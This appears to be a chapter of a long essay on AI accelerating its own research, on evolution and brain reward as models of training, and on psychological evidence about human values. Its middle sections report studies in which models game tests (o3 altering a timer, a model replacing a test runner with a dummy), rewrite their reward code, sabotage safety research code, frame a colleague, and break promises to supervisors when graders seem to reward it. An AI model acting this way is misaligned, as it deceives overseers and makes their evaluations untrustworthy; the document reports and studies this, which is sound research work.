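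In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

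A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, showed a Claude model the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's choice better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models were evidently useful for catching mistakes, but good researchers still had better judgement.

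OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were then working 3.1 days for every day of human work, but over half of their successes on four- to eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

In November a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them with no intervention at all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures:

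| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may reflect better delegation. The averages combine very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Staff complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". In the sample of ideas they discussed, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

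### How much faster is progress?

More code and more finished tasks do not necessarily mean better AI, so METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how quickly the models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models' ability at well-defined tasks was rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

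The evidence is the best so far, but it has serious limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Nobody ran a controlled experiment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Epoch AI also found an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train their models.

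Even an exact figure of 1.9 would not determine p. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with both steady progress at the new rate and the early part of an explosive curve. Telling them apart would require measuring several generations of models on the same scale. That is becoming difficult because the models' abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

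In Yudkowsky's scheme, AI development goes through a period of strong domination by programmers, when the AI does much of the work but nearly all overall progress depends on human creativity. In the next period, weak domination, people and AI make the same kinds of improvement, but people are better at it. The leading companies seem to be between the two. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote. The shift Yudkowsky predicted has begun, but it is not yet clear whether AI will come to lead.

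### What could slow the loop

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI takes over 90 per cent of research and does it 100 times as fast, research overall goes only about nine times as fast, because people still do the remaining tenth at the old pace. If Claude had done its 26 per cent of Anthropic's work instantly and given no other help, the company would have moved 1.35 times as fast. To explain most of a doubling in speed, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people led.

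Computing power is the hardest of the likely bottlenecks to remove. An AI can think of an experiment in seconds, but testing it may require thousands of chips for weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing devoted to training models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers soon used about 85 per cent of the freed capacity to train other models. They evidently already had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, and large numbers of automated researchers would add to the backlog.

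AI could respond by getting more out of each chip. It can write faster code, drop bad ideas earlier and test the rest on small models. But small tests can mislead. The method in the supervision experiment, for example, did not transfer cleanly. Economists disagree about how far thinking can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at four AI companies' spending in 2025 and got opposite answers from two reasonable economic models. Researchers and computing power could readily substitute for each other in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

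Checking is already a bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. AI can do some of the reviewing, and Anthropic calculated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated manuscripts because of a sign error the day after publishing them, and revised fourteen others. Research on AI rarely comes with a proof, and a flawed result may look like progress until someone has built on it.

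Judgement may be a more temporary obstacle. Anthropic suspects that AI will acquire research taste, as it has other abilities it once lacked, and the rise from 51 to 64 per cent on its test is mild evidence for this. It also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes less taste than coming up with a new idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports tests in which agents still struggled when nobody defined the problem for them, though it calls the findings tentative and proposes testing newer models.

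Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that acceleration seen mostly on well-defined tasks will carry over to the rest of research, which nobody has shown. The evidence favours continued acceleration for now, but it does not support confidence in an intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips cannot grow as fast as software can improve.

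Whether Good's intelligence explosion will happen is therefore still an open question, but the danger does not depend on it. If the pace of progress only doubles, people have half as long to find and correct each model's faults before the next one arrives. Anthropic worries that small faults could grow as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on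 AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

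## Evolution and reward as models of training

The danger of faster progress depends partly on what the resulting machines pursue. Developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to score higher, and writers on AI risk looked to biology to see what such a process does to a mind. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people mostly want other things, so if training works like evolution, an AI will probably not care about its score. But laboratory rats that could stimulate their own brains wanted little else, and if training has a similar effect, an AI may care only about its score.

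### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1992 that organisms are adaptation-executers, meaning that they act on the drives evolution gave them rather than aiming to leave descendants. The usual example is the taste for sweetness. Early humans who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and raised more children. Their descendants inherited the liking but no wish to spread their genes, so they eat sweets even when sugar harms them. Cats, which come from a long line of strict meat-eaters, have a broken copy of a gene for detecting sugar and are indifferent to it.

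Sex and status follow the same pattern. Couples who want sex use contraception, and women in South Korea now have fewer than one child each on average. People compete for the admiration of strangers online who will never help them find a mate or feed a child. Few men donate sperm, though a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would. The evidence supports this claim about organisms, which requires evolved drives but not evolved modules for reasoning.

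Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2007, and by 2022 it was one of his main reasons for pessimism. Step by step, the inference is:

1. Natural selection scored organisms by one simple measure, how many copies of their genes reached later generations.
2. It did not produce animals that care about that measure. It produced drives that went along with a high score in ancestral conditions.
3. Once people were clever enough to change their conditions, the drives and the score came apart.
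4. Training also scores a network by its behaviour, and keeps whatever internal machinery produced that behaviour.
5. A trained AI will therefore probably want things that went along with a high score in training, and may do something quite different when it has new options.

The move from step 2 to step 4 is the weakest point. Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century, so natural selection could not have favoured people who aimed at it. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and developers' intentions before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an aim that refers to any of them. People have also done very well so far by evolution's measure, with more than eight billion alive. Yudkowsky worried about the trend as ability grows, though, and the low birth rates of rich countries fit that worry.

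### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argued that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Evolution shapes a mind only indirectly, by adjusting the genes that set up a brain's reward circuits and its way of learning. The brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope calculated that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Training directly adjusts the weights that hold the mind itself, and developers keep the result, whereas everything an animal learned is lost when it dies.

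The "sharp left turn" of Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up, much as human abilities outran evolution. Pope explained the human case by culture, which let people keep some of what each generation learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers cannot make a similar gain, because they do not already discard what a model has learned after every billion steps. Pope allowed that AI could still improve very fast by doing AI research, but saw no reason to expect this to resemble human evolution.

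Pope made a similar point about goals. He treated people who hunted gazelles and people who buy ice cream as different "training runs". Someone today eats ice cream, receives a reward in the brain, and wants it again. This is normal reward learning, and a developer can avoid the equivalent by not rewarding bad behaviour. A real parallel would need one system that learned in one setting and then behaved differently in another. Pope compared writers who draw lessons from evolution to car makers who study a rival company run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps.

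Critics replied that the hard part is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Graders make mistakes, and when an AI keeps learning as it acts in the world, its developers have decided how reward is calculated but no longer see each case, which puts them in much the same position as evolution. Another reply compares all of training to evolution and a single conversation to a lifetime, because what a language model learns during a conversation is usually lost afterwards. The comparison is loose, since training gives a model far more knowledge and skill than genes give a baby.

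A better reply comes from machine learning. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. This is the parallel Pope asked for, with one trained system in two settings. It supports the modest version of the evolutionary argument, that a high score does not show which goal produced it. Because experiments like this exist, the comparison with evolution is no longer needed as evidence for that claim. Pope's objection does succeed against the stronger version, because the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is very weak evidence of how large the corresponding gap will be for an AI.

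Pope considered learning within a human lifetime a better guide to training than evolution, though he called that a very low bar. The reward system is the part of the brain that matters most for this comparison.

### The rats and the dopamine signal

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats at McGill. Each rat could press a lever to send itself a brief electric current. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour for no other reward, and in later experiments some pressed it thousands of times. When researchers let hungry rats choose between food and stimulation for only an hour a day, some chose stimulation until they starved.

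Much of this effect involves dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal such as a light. He, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that the neurons report a prediction error:

error = reward received + discounted expected future reward − what was expected

Suppose the juice is worth 10, the light comes one step before it, and the brain values a reward one step away at 90 per cent of its full worth. The error then changes as the monkey learns:

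| Moment | Reward received | Discounted future reward | Expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives for the first time | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The neurons behaved in roughly this way. At first they fired in a burst at the juice. Later the burst moved to the light, and when the juice failed to arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate. In this case neuroscientists borrowed from AI, where Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed the formula in the 1980s. Later experiments strengthened the theory by showing that artificial bursts of dopamine can make rats learn connections they would otherwise ignore. Researchers still argue about whether dopamine carries one such signal or several, but the main idea has held up well.

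### Wireheading

Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word comes from science fiction about people with wires in their brains. Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* that if people could control their own pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and "that would be the end of everything".

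Lenat's program Eurisko had already provided an example in software. It gave credit to rules that had contributed to useful discoveries, and one rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed idealised agents that could alter their own inputs, and concluded that one built to maximise reward would choose to deceive itself.

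Some writers found this reassuring. They argued that an agent that learns from reward would improve only until it was clever enough to control the reward signal itself. After that, no useful work could bring it as much reward, so it would do nothing but trigger the signal, like the rat at its lever. Reward-trained machines might therefore never become very capable. The AI researcher Joscha Bach later put this as a joke theorem: no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. Others thought the same premise made such agents dangerous. An agent that had seized its reward would want to keep it forever, and by Omohundro's argument it would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

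The prediction that such machines would stall has so far been wrong. Since 2024, developers have trained language models with far more reinforcement learning, and the models have become better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. One reason they haven't stalled is that most models have had no easy access to their reward signal. Another is that the rat experiments may have shown less than people thought. The prediction error changes an animal's brain after the animal acts, so a rat presses the lever again because the last press altered its brain. The rat had no plan to obtain stimulation before an experimenter supplied the wire.

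### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built this point into a general argument in 2022. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may eventually work out that the button changes how it thinks. But training has strengthened its interest in rubbish, and if it pressed the button itself, it would come to care about the button instead and stop picking up rubbish. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as someone who loves their family has a reason to avoid heroin even if they know how it works.

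Turner answered the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that seek it. He used the idea of adaptation-executers to argue against expecting trained agents to wirehead.

Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward really is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the highest is pursuing reward in a fairly literal sense. Turner later also conceded that he had pictured a learner that forms its values before it knows what reward is, as children do. Language models know the concept before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He still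 predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

Steven Byrnes, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed theory of the brain. His *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, more than 90 per cent of the brain, includes the cortex and the cerebellum and learns from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. According to his *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these innate drives. Recent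 catalogues of brain cells fit the division, because the steering regions contain many specialised cell types while the cortex largely repeats the same ones.

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a reward learner need not wirehead. An agent that has come to want a button pressed may regard cutting into the wall to short-circuit the wire as vandalism, though it could become hooked if it ever tried. He doesn't find this comforting, because the agent may still push people aside to reach the button. He thinks most people avoid such ruthlessness because of particular social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a very powerful AI safe. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that neuroscientists interested in AI study how rewards change the brain but almost never study the reward function itself.

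Evolution turned sweetness, a means to nourishment, into an end. Designers can also make means into ends, and do so deliberately. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that when people write or teach a reward function, they reward steps they believe will lead to what they want. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture of means and ends is enough to produce severe misalignment.

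Byrnes's account is the best available link between neuroscience and this question, but it concerns machines that never stop learning and get nearly all their tendencies from reinforcement learning. Language models get many of their tendencies from predicting human text. It is unclear whether his warning applies to future AI, and present systems can test only parts of it.

### Cheating on the test

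Reward hacking means scoring well on a training reward in a way its designers did not intend. It is much more common than wireheading, which means tampering with the reward signal itself. A model that makes a test pass without fixing the program is reward hacking but not wireheading.

METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. When told to make a program faster, it sometimes changed the timer instead. METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This looks very like the behaviour of an adaptation-executer, such as a biologist who understands exactly what natural selection favoured and still decides not to have children.

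Models have rarely interfered with the reward signal itself. In 2024 Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattery to altering a checklist, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote this code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This result supports Turner's view more than the analogy with rats, but it also shows that the behaviour can arise without direct training.

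Training a model to have good character does not reliably prevent it from learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded hacking, then gave it problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating on one set of these problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Copies that had first learned a constitution, including a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat on such problems, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the training, so the constitution training still had some effect.

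### Does cheating spread?

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and reason about harmful goals. The researchers had taught the models possible ways to cheat, through documents or instructions, and trained them on tasks from Anthropic's production training. In one test, a model that had learned to cheat tried to sabotage code for safety research about 12 per cent of the time.

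Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four open models and programming problems with three available hacks. When the instructions described the hacks, all four models learned to use them, even though the same instructions told them not to. The wider effects varied widely. In one test, an AI that helps with trading can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. One run of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model did so 71 per cent of the time, while a gpt-oss-20b run that had also learned to hack never did. Most other tests showed much lower rates.

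Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no spread from cheating to other misbehavior. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of tasks and let the models find the hacks on their own. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before on tests of sabotage, blackmail and bad character. Adding strongly worded orders never to cheat, then rewarding the model for breaking them, made no difference.

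Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that their models had mostly learned a set of tricks, with only a slight general tendency to use them. In unfamiliar settings, the models often gave up after trying one exploit or didn't look for one. Of all the results, this one most clearly supports viewing the models as adaptation-executers, because a model with a high score as its goal would have searched harder. They acknowledge that longer or better training might have given a different result.

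In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied why learning to cheat sometimes leads a model to misbehave more widely. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests until it cheated nearly every time. They then scored its wider misbehaviour from 0 to 1 across ten measures.

| Training | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Hacking, with no attempt to prevent the spread | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
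| Hacking, with a statement during training that it was acceptable | About the same as models that never learned to hack |
| Hacking, after 56,000 documents presenting it as useful | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

Telling the model that hacking was acceptable stopped the spread, even though the tests and rewards stayed the same, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. The most likely explanation is that models pick up from human writing the idea that people who cheat are bad in other ways too, so rewarding cheating also strengthens those other traits unless something separates them from cheating. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour. The analogies to rats and evolution did not suggest anything like this, because neither involves a learner already trained on human writing.

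The documents did not have the intended effect. The model trained on them defended reward hacking even when challenged and approved more of its own hacks, but it misbehaved more than the others. Its stated beliefs were a poor guide to how training would change it. Jose and Stastny used one model and a modest number of documents, so larger efforts might succeed.

### Do models pursue the reward?

None of these experiments shows whether a model cares about reward itself. A model that gives honest answers may value honesty or may only expect a grader to prefer it, and its behavior will look the same as long as the grader does prefer it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two motives. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents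 stated that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy then favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

The study used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job.

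| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. The tendency to follow the grader's preference also rose on average across 14 coding tests where the choice was only about style, such as which quotation marks to use. In another case, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray note suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

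This is the best evidence so far for the worry that began with the rats, and it counts against the simplest reading of Turner's 2022 argument. It fits his later concession, because o3 knew what graders were before its reinforcement learning began. But following a grader's preferences falls far short of seizing the reward signal. The o3 versions also had none of the safety training that OpenAI gives finished models. And the documents might have made honesty more prominent in general, which would explain why both early copies broke fewer promises than the unaltered model.

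Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On a question of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained model based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Cheating and pursuing reward are separate tendencies, because a model can learn one trick and repeat it without reasoning about graders. However, extensive training in cheating can evidently increase both.

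The early writers expected a machine that pursued its reward to become useless or to seize the reward signal by force. A model that tries to do what its graders reward can instead remain very useful. But it would pass an honesty test whenever it believed the test rewarded honesty, so its developers could not rely on the result.

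## Human values in the brain

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the fullest case from psychology and neuroscience that nobody knows how to write human values down and program them into a machine. Doing so might seem safer than training with rewards, which indicate what people want only indirectly and can lead a machine to learn to please its graders instead.

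They began with a genie that no one can stop. It will return in fifty years, ask for a set of moral principles, and enforce them exactly as worded throughout the universe. The obvious answers all go wrong:

| Principle | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience |
| Minimise suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
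| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Never harm humans | Exploit any gap in the definitions of "harm" and "humans" |

A better scientific definition of pleasure would not help. Neuroscientists had come to think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small areas of the brain add to a sensation. A machine using that definition could add the gloss to the sensation of lying still.

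The genie is only a thought experiment, so Muehlhauser and Helm looked for stronger evidence in the brain. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People often don't know the real reasons for their choices, so they can't reliably say what they value.
2. Irrelevant cues, such as smells, sway moral judgements.
3. Several systems in the brain work out the value of things together, so scientists can't read off a simple list of values there either.
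4. Human values are therefore too complex for anyone to write down at present.
5. Letting a machine learn values from examples is also unsafe, because it may learn the wrong pattern.
6. Designers must therefore make the machine's goals explicit. The most promising way is to specify a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, doubted that the psychology strengthened the case. His doubt was reasonable, because human values could be too numerous to list even if everyone knew their own perfectly, and people could be quite wrong about even a simple value. The first three steps mainly rule out shortcuts, such as asking people what they value or scanning their brains.

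### Do people know their own reasons?

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People pointed out the swap only 13 per cent of the time. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as "I like her smile", even when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

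The basic result is easy to reproduce. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps at the time. But the detection rate varies with the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 per cent between sad ones, including those they mentioned only afterwards.

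It is less clear that people are blind to the swap. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported only about 10 per cent of swaps as they happened, but over half when researchers asked later. Some may have claimed with hindsight to have noticed when they had not. To avoid relying on what people said, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. They did this while showing people the picture they had supposedly chosen, before asking for their reasons. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and people admitted to having noticed swaps they had not mentioned.

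Grassi and colleagues go too far in calling this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps and keep quiet, since a person's pupils might respond to a change that the person has not consciously noticed. In the first experiment, only 11 people had trials in which they reported nothing either at the time or afterwards. The experiment also gave people five seconds to look at each picture and used no conjuring, so its swaps were easier to spot than Johansson's. Even so, the original experiment could not rule out that some people noticed the swap and politely made up a reason for the wrong picture, which would not show ignorance of their own minds.

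Muehlhauser and Helm's other evidence came from split-brain patients. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of their brains. Researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half of one patient's brain, and he got up and walked. The word had not reached the left half, which controlled his speech, but when they asked him why he had got up, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that invents explanations for what the person does.

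Later work has challenged a different conclusion from these patients, that the operation leaves two separate minds in one head. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in view, by speaking or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. The invented explanations are still striking, but they come from very few people. They show that a person who doesn't know the real reason for what they did may sincerely give a false one, but not how often this ignorance occurs in people with intact brains.

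Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested that more directly. People made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They then estimated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much weight each feature had actually carried. In the first study, the estimated and calculated weights had an average correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a study of choices between films, the correlation was 0.57.

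People might have worked out their reasons by watching their own behaviour, as a stranger could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This contradicts Muehlhauser and Helm's claim that people know their own desires the same way they know other people's.

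The finding has limits. Many people in the housing studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the match was still good when they were excluded. People were also less accurate about how they had combined the features than about which ones mattered. They were also picking from a list of named features, whereas in everyday choices people may never think of what influenced them. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, for example, notes that people like familiar things more but typically don't mention familiarity as a reason. The evidence supports the modest version of the first premise, that people sometimes misreport their reasons, but for at least some ordinary choices it refutes the stronger version, that they have no special access to those reasons.

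### Clean hands and moral judgement

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that moral judgements change significantly if a room smells of fresh bread or contains a trace of foul-smelling joke-shop spray, or if people feel clean. This has turned out to be the weakest part of their evidence. The study they cite on pleasant smells was about how well people did tasks and whether they helped others, not how they judged right and wrong. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the experiments on disgust and found only a small average effect on moral judgement, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

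The research on cleanliness is more confusing. The study that Muehlhauser and Helm cite found that people who felt clean judged others more harshly. Simone Schnall and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in 2008, that thinking about cleanliness, or washing one's hands after feeling disgust, made people more lenient. Both results could be true if the effect depended on whose cleanliness people had in mind, but an explanation this flexible could fit almost any result.

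Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, 2014) repeated both of Schnall's experiments with the original materials and much larger groups, of 208 and 126 people. If the effects were as large as Schnall reported, each repeat had more than a 99 per cent chance of detecting them. Johnson and his colleagues found no evidence that cleanliness affected moral judgments.

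Schnall, in *Clean Data*, replied that so many people in the new experiments had given the most severe ratings that the scale could not register a difference. Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, suggested that the effect occurs only in people who are not paying much attention, and found it in such people in an online study. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* now lists seven replications, of which three failed, three succeeded and one was unclear. The failure in large groups deserves more weight than this count gives it, because the count treats small and large studies alike. The effect may exist under narrow conditions, but it does not support a general claim about human morality.

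In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects had appeared in 97 per cent of the originals but appeared in only 36 per cent of the repeats. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, argued that this mattered for AI. They expected future machines to infer human values by watching what people do, and thought that psychology could provide a good starting guess. A machine with a better guess would need fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while it learned, but errors in the psychology would carry over into the guess.

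Sarma and colleagues therefore proposed that researchers identify the "linchpin" findings about human values, those that many others depend on, and try to replicate them before anyone built on them. They also wanted to settle major disputes, such as whether emotions are inherited programs or largely constructed from social experience. The advice was sensible, but developers trained language models on human writing without first settling any theory of emotion, so unreliable psychology research has done less damage to AI than Sarma and colleagues feared.

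The second premise has been refuted for disgust and is doubtful for cleanliness. Muehlhauser and Helm could have made the same point by citing evidence that the wording of a choice changes people's answers, a finding other psychologists have reproduced many times.

### How the brain works out value

The neuroscience of choice has held up better. Researchers who recorded from single neurons in monkeys found some that fire faster when the monkey is offered something it values more. This was a surprise, because economists had long said that people behave *as if* they calculated the value of their options, and here were neurons that seemed to represent such values. But these values depend partly on what the animal or person is looking at and already owns.

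Muehlhauser and Helm emphasised the difference between two ways of valuing an action. Habit-based, or model-free, valuation favours actions that have been rewarded before. Goal-directed, or model-based, valuation uses knowledge of how the world works to predict an action's results.

Researchers can distinguish habit from planning with a simple game. Pressing the left button usually takes a player to a red room and pressing the right one to a blue room, but three times in ten the rooms are reversed. Suppose a player presses left, arrives in the blue room, and wins money there. Habit would tend to make the player press left again, because pressing left led to a win, while planning would tend to make the player press right, because that usually leads to the blue room. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found that people's choices in such a game reflected both habit and planning, as did the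 learning signals in their brains.

Neuroscientists still use the distinction, but many now doubt that it marks two separate systems. The best evidence for habits comes from rats, which after long training may keep pressing a lever for food even when researchers have made the food repellent to them. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to create habits of this kind in people in the laboratory. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave players of Daw's game clearer instructions, and the players then relied almost entirely on planning. Some apparent habits in earlier studies may have come from players who were planning but had misunderstood the rules.

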